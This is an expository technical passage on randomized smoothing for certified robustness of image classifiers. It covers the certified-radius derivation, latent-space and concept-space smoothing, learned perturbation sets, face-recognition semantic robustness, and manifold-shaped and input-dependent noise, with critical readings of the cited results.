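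## Randomized smoothing along latent and data directions

Deterministic proofs become harder to obtain as the generator grows. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it only needs to run the networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the input could move before the vote might change. The guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the vote rather than to the original classifier.

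### The certified radius

Let h(x) be the class that f most often gives to x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose f gives class A to these noisy copies with probability at least p, which is above one half. An attacker then moves the input a distance d in some direction. The argument for how far A's share of the vote can fall goes back to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019):

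1. The noisy copies keep the same bell-shaped distribution, but its centre moves by d.
2. The move makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. The change depends only on how far an image lies along the direction of the move.
3. A therefore loses the most votes if f answers A only on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. For A to have probability p before the move, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.
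4. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − d ahead, and A's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

No classifier with the same p can lose more votes than this one, so for any f the vote is constant within the radius

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The exact value of p is unknown, so it must be estimated from samples. The method uses a small first batch of noisy copies to choose the class, then a second batch to count how often f returns that class. A binomial test on this count gives a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. With 100 copies in the second batch and α = 0.001, the method abstains unless f returns the chosen class for at least 66 of them.

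Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p. The lower bound then solves pⁿ = α, where n is the number of copies, so the sample size caps the radius:

| Unanimous votes (α = 0.001) | Lower bound on p | Largest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |

### Noise in a latent code

Smoothing in latent space adds Gaussian noise n to the latent code z, and h(z) is the class that f most often gives to G(z + n). The same derivation applies because it holds for any function of a vector with Gaussian noise, including a generator followed by a classifier. The generator can be as large as computing time allows, and the noise can spread in every latent direction.

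The radius becomes a distance in latent space, and the certificate covers the images G(z + ζ) with ‖ζ‖ < r. In the invented digit generator, any latent radius reaches 50 times as far in stroke thickness as in faint texture. As with deterministic proofs, the certificate does not cover real photographs that the generator cannot reproduce.

### Learned perturbation sets

A latent radius is hard to interpret unless we know how it corresponds to changes that occur in practice. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) make this connection by training a conditional VAE on pairs of clean and altered images. The learned set contains every image the VAE generates from a given clean image and a latent code within a chosen radius, much like the sets that Wu and colleagues later gave to a deterministic verifier. Wong and Kolter say the outputs avoid the usual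 blur of a VAE because the generator learns the alteration rather than the whole image.

They propose two conditions for evaluating such a set. For each altered image in held-out data, the set should contain a member close to it, and random members should be likely to resemble it. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained conditional VAE satisfies both conditions, but note that real VAEs may not reach the theoretical optimum. The first condition matters more for a certificate, since the certificate does not cover alterations missing from the set. Attackers look for the worst member of the set, and neither condition limits how strange that member can be.

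One experiment altered CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation. Wong and Kolter chose latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the codes of real corruptions, so a certified radius of 3.9 would cover about half of those codes. The table gives accuracy after different kinds of training, with the last two columns measured under an attack that searches the learned set.

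| Training | Clean images | Corruptions seen in training | Three new corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Pixel attacks (ℓ2) | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| Recorded corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
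| Worst cases from the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Random samples gave nearly all the benefit at a radius of 3.9, and searching for worst cases mattered mainly at the larger radius. The attacks use the same generator as training, which favours the last two rows, but those rows also did best on the three new corruptions.

In a second experiment, a model learned lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the materials in each scene. Compared with training on the recorded photographs, training on worst cases raised accuracy under the strongest latent attack from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under the recorded lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

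Wong and Kolter also apply randomized smoothing directly to the latent code in both settings, which certifies robustness to every perturbation within a latent ball rather than only to a particular attack.

### Named directions for face recognition

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) restricts the noise to five directions in StyleGAN's 512-dimensional latent space, which change pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. If the rows of V are these directions and δ holds one coefficient for each, the generator G turns the latent code z into the changed face G(z + Vᵀδ).

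Each direction has its own budget εᵢ: 0.2 for gender, 0.8 for smile and 0.5 for the other three. Pérez and colleagues chose the budgets by looking at many generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change while the person arguably stayed the same. The allowed changes form an ellipsoid,

Σᵢ (δᵢ/εᵢ)² ≤ 1,

so a face that uses the whole smile budget must leave the other attributes alone. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, the certificate covers every δ with

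√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely person. If p_B = 1 − p_A and the noise is equal in all directions, this is the earlier formula.

They tested three recognition systems, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, on 100,000 generated identities. Under a PGD attack within the ellipsoid, the systems still recognised 84.9%, 76.9% and 71.0% of the faces. All three were disproportionately sensitive to eyeglasses. Pérez and colleagues also computed certificates for 500 identities, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They call the certified accuracy within the identity-preserving region "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the systems.

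That conclusion does not follow. The lack of a certificate does not show that an adversarial example exists, and the certificates apply to the vote over noisy faces, while the attacks targeted the original systems.

The noise may explain part of the low result. In one setting, Pérez and colleagues gave each direction a standard deviation equal to its budget. The sum in the ellipsoid formula then averages 5 for a noisy face, and about 96% of noisy faces fall outside the region meant to preserve identity. Certifying the whole region would require the system to recognise the original person in at least 84% of the noisy faces, many of which may look like somebody else. Halving the standard deviations still leaves 55% of noisy faces outside the region and raises the required share to 97.7%.

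Pérez and colleagues warn that the directions also remain partly entangled, so a change along the smile direction may alter other features, and that StyleGAN sometimes adds artefacts.

### Smoothed accuracy and certified radius

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026) compares an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck model and smooths both in latent space and in a space of concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to choose a class. People sometimes expect such models to be more robust because their reasoning is easier to inspect.

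The study uses two data sets. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the study keeps 15 of its concepts. RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 photographs of ten easily distinguished classes, with 18 attributes. For each data set, the researchers train a generator with an added layer that lets them switch individual concepts on or off. All test images are generated, and the study uses only those on which the two classifiers agree, with their shared answer as the label. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with that original answer, which nobody checks against the image.

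The table gives the latent-space results for birds. The certified radius is an average over images that the vote classifies correctly without abstaining.

| σ | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: radius | Bottleneck: accuracy | Bottleneck: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

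The bottleneck gave no advantage except slightly higher accuracy at the lowest noise level. For both models, accuracy fell as the radius rose, which the formula r = σΦ⁻¹(p) explains. More noise splits the vote and lowers p, but the radius can still rise because σ is larger. For the ordinary classifier, σ grew 30-fold between the first and last rows, while the radius grew only 5.5-fold.

The averages also make the higher noise levels look better than they are, because they exclude images that lose their certificate. If each failure counts as a radius of zero, the ordinary classifier's average peaks at 0.084 for σ = 0.10 and falls to 0.079 for σ = 0.30, so the last increase in the table comes entirely from excluding the failures.

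On RIVAL-10, both models kept 100% accuracy at every noise level, with a radius of about 2.46σ. This is close to the largest radius possible with the study's 1,000 noisy copies, so it mostly reflects the sample size and cannot distinguish the two models.

#### Flipping concepts

For the concept certificate, the noise flips each concept independently with probability ρ, and the radius is the number of deliberate flips that cannot change the vote. The case of a single flip shows how this works. In the worst case, all the votes against class A come from copies in which the noise flipped the very concept that the attacker will flip. Those copies have a total probability of ρ before the attack and 1 − ρ after it, so the share of votes against A grows from 1 − p to at most (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Keeping this below one half requires

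p > 1 − ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

A needs 97.4% of the vote when ρ is 0.05, but only 87.5% when ρ is 0.20. With more noise, the same majority guarantees robustness to a larger perturbation, as it does with a larger σ.

On the bird images, the ordinary classifier's smoothed accuracy was 95.1% at ρ = 0.10, yet its average certified radius was 0.002 flips. The vote almost always returned the original answer, but the margin was hardly ever large enough to guarantee that one flip wouldn't change it. On RIVAL-10, the average radius rose from 1.0 to 3.0 flips as ρ went from 0.05 to 0.20. With 1,000 copies and ρ = 0.05, even a unanimous vote can certify only one flip.

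The models ranked differently under attack. The bottleneck model resisted latent attacks better than the ordinary classifier but was easier to fool by changing concepts. Smoothing made both models more robust to both kinds of attack.

### Noise shaped by nearby images

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, dispense with the generator. Their method, published in November 2026, estimates from the training images themselves which changes are natural near x:

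1. Find the 500 training images closest to x in pixel distance.
2. Compute the principal components of these neighbours, which serve as local principal directions, and the variance λ along each.
3. Add Gaussian noise to x with standard deviation σ√λ along each direction and none along any other.
4. Classify the noisy copies, take the vote and calculate r as before.

The formula for r assumes equal noise in all directions. Whitening, which divides the position along each principal direction by √λ, makes the noise equal, so the formula applies in the whitened coordinates. Undoing the whitening turns the certified ball of radius r into an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each principal direction.

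For example, 100 unanimous votes with σ = 0.5 give r ≈ 0.75. The ellipsoid then reaches 1.5 along a direction with variance 4, but only 0.075 along one with variance 0.01. The noise sizes that Niazi and colleagues report for photographs of faces imply an average variance of about 7 per direction, for a reach of about 2.0.

#### Results on faces

The main test used a ResNet-18 that predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling. Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the vote is both correct and certified. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the shaped noise, equal to the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and 45% with equal noise in all directions.

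Under strong noise, the classifier predicts "no smile" for nearly every image. Niazi and colleagues show that this largely explains its 45% accuracy, since a little under half of the images have no smile. The average certified radius under this noise was 0.750, the maximum possible with 100 votes, compared with 0.678 under the shaped noise. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so a large radius alone is not evidence of quality.

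The comparison also gives the two methods very different amounts of noise. At σ = 0.5, noise in all 150,528 pixel dimensions had a typical length of 194, compared with 30 for the shaped noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore also tested two other kinds of noise with the same length as the shaped noise, one spread over all pixel dimensions and the other spread equally over the local principal directions.

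| σ | All dimensions, same σ | All dimensions, same length | Local directions, equal noise | Local directions, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

At σ = 0.5, matching the length accounted for 35 of the 46 points between the first and last columns. Restricting the noise to local directions added 9 points, and shaping it by the variances added 2. At σ = 1.0, the restriction to local directions accounted for most of the difference. The main results use 100 test images, so a two-point gap is a difference of two images. Niazi and colleagues report that the gap between their method and ordinary smoothing persisted with up to 1,000 images. The contribution of the shaping is less certain.

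The method also did better than ordinary smoothing on other tasks. At σ = 0.5, it certified the correct facial region for 84.3% of pixels, compared with 26.9% for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, with noise added to a vector of concept activations instead of pixels, certified accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 0%.

#### What the ellipsoid contains

The ellipsoid covers large changes along at most 500 local directions but no change, however small, along the other 150,000 or so. A second photograph of the same person would almost certainly differ a little along those other directions and so fall outside the certificate. Ordinary smoothing at a small σ covers smaller changes, but in every direction.

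Changes within the ellipsoid look more like changes in content than pixel noise does. Niazi and colleagues describe altered smiles, opened and closed mouths, and changes in eye shape, skin tone and hair. This is a problem for a smile classifier, because if a change turns a neutral face into a smiling one, the correct label changes but the vote is certified to stay the same. Nobody checked how many certified images kept their true label.

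The region is also flat, whereas the data manifold curves. Every image in it is x plus a weighted combination of differences between neighbouring photographs, so a large step can produce something like a double exposure. Niazi and colleagues prove that their ellipsoid approaches the ideal one for a smooth manifold when there are many close neighbours. The theorem applies to an ellipsoid with only as many directions as the manifold has dimensions, but the main experiments keep all the directions that 500 neighbours provide. The statistical guarantee holds without this theorem, but the claim that the ellipsoid follows the data depends on it.

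Pixel distance must also be a sensible way to find neighbours. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that this is more plausible for aligned faces than for ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

### When the noise depends on the input

Using different noise for different inputs is an older idea. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that an input near the decision boundary keeps its correct answer only if the noise is small, while one far away can tolerate more noise and get a larger radius. But the derivation of r compares the votes at two inputs, and it fails if the noise has a different shape at each.

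In high dimensions, even a slight change in σ between inputs is enough to break the certificate. Noise with σ = 0.5 in 150,528 dimensions has a length of about 194.0, which varies by only about 0.35 from sample to sample. Raising σ by 1%, to 0.505, increases the typical length to 195.9. A classifier could answer A for images within 195 of x and B for those further away. The vote at x with σ = 0.5 would then be almost unanimously for A, but it would be almost unanimously for B at a neighbouring input with σ = 0.505, however close the two inputs are. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like this, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any classifier.

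Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) show in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that input-dependent smoothing suffers from a curse of dimensionality, and that earlier methods lacked valid guarantees because they ignored it. A guarantee is possible if the noise level changes slowly enough, in relative terms, between inputs. They built such a method and tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It eased some problems of ordinary smoothing, but according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, it did not notably improve certified accuracy.

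Niazi and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the noise shape at x. Let h_x be the vote with noise shaped by the neighbours of x. They certify that h_x(z) = h_x(x) for every z in the ellipsoid. This is valid because both sides use the same noise, as in the original derivation.

However, a deployed system receives only z, not x. It would look up the neighbours of z and return h_z(z), which the certificate does not cover. The noise around z may lie along slightly different directions, in which case the two sets of noisy images barely overlap and the general argument gives no guarantee. This gap does not arise in ordinary smoothing, because h_x and h_z are the same function.

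The certificate does carry over in one case, when x and z have exactly the same 500 neighbours. The covariance depends only on which images those are, so h_x and h_z are then identical. With an exact neighbour search, this holds whenever the distance from x to z is less than half the gap between the distances from x to its 500th and 501st neighbours. In a large data set that gap is likely to be very small.

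Smoothing in the latent space of a fixed generator can vary the noise between images and keep the guarantee. The noise added to every latent code has the same distribution, so the derivation holds in latent space, and the generator's Jacobian maps this noise to different changes in different images. Wong and Kolter's generator is a partial exception because it also takes the clean image as input. A system that receives only a foggy photograph would have to recover the clean one before it could run the same vote over noisy samples.
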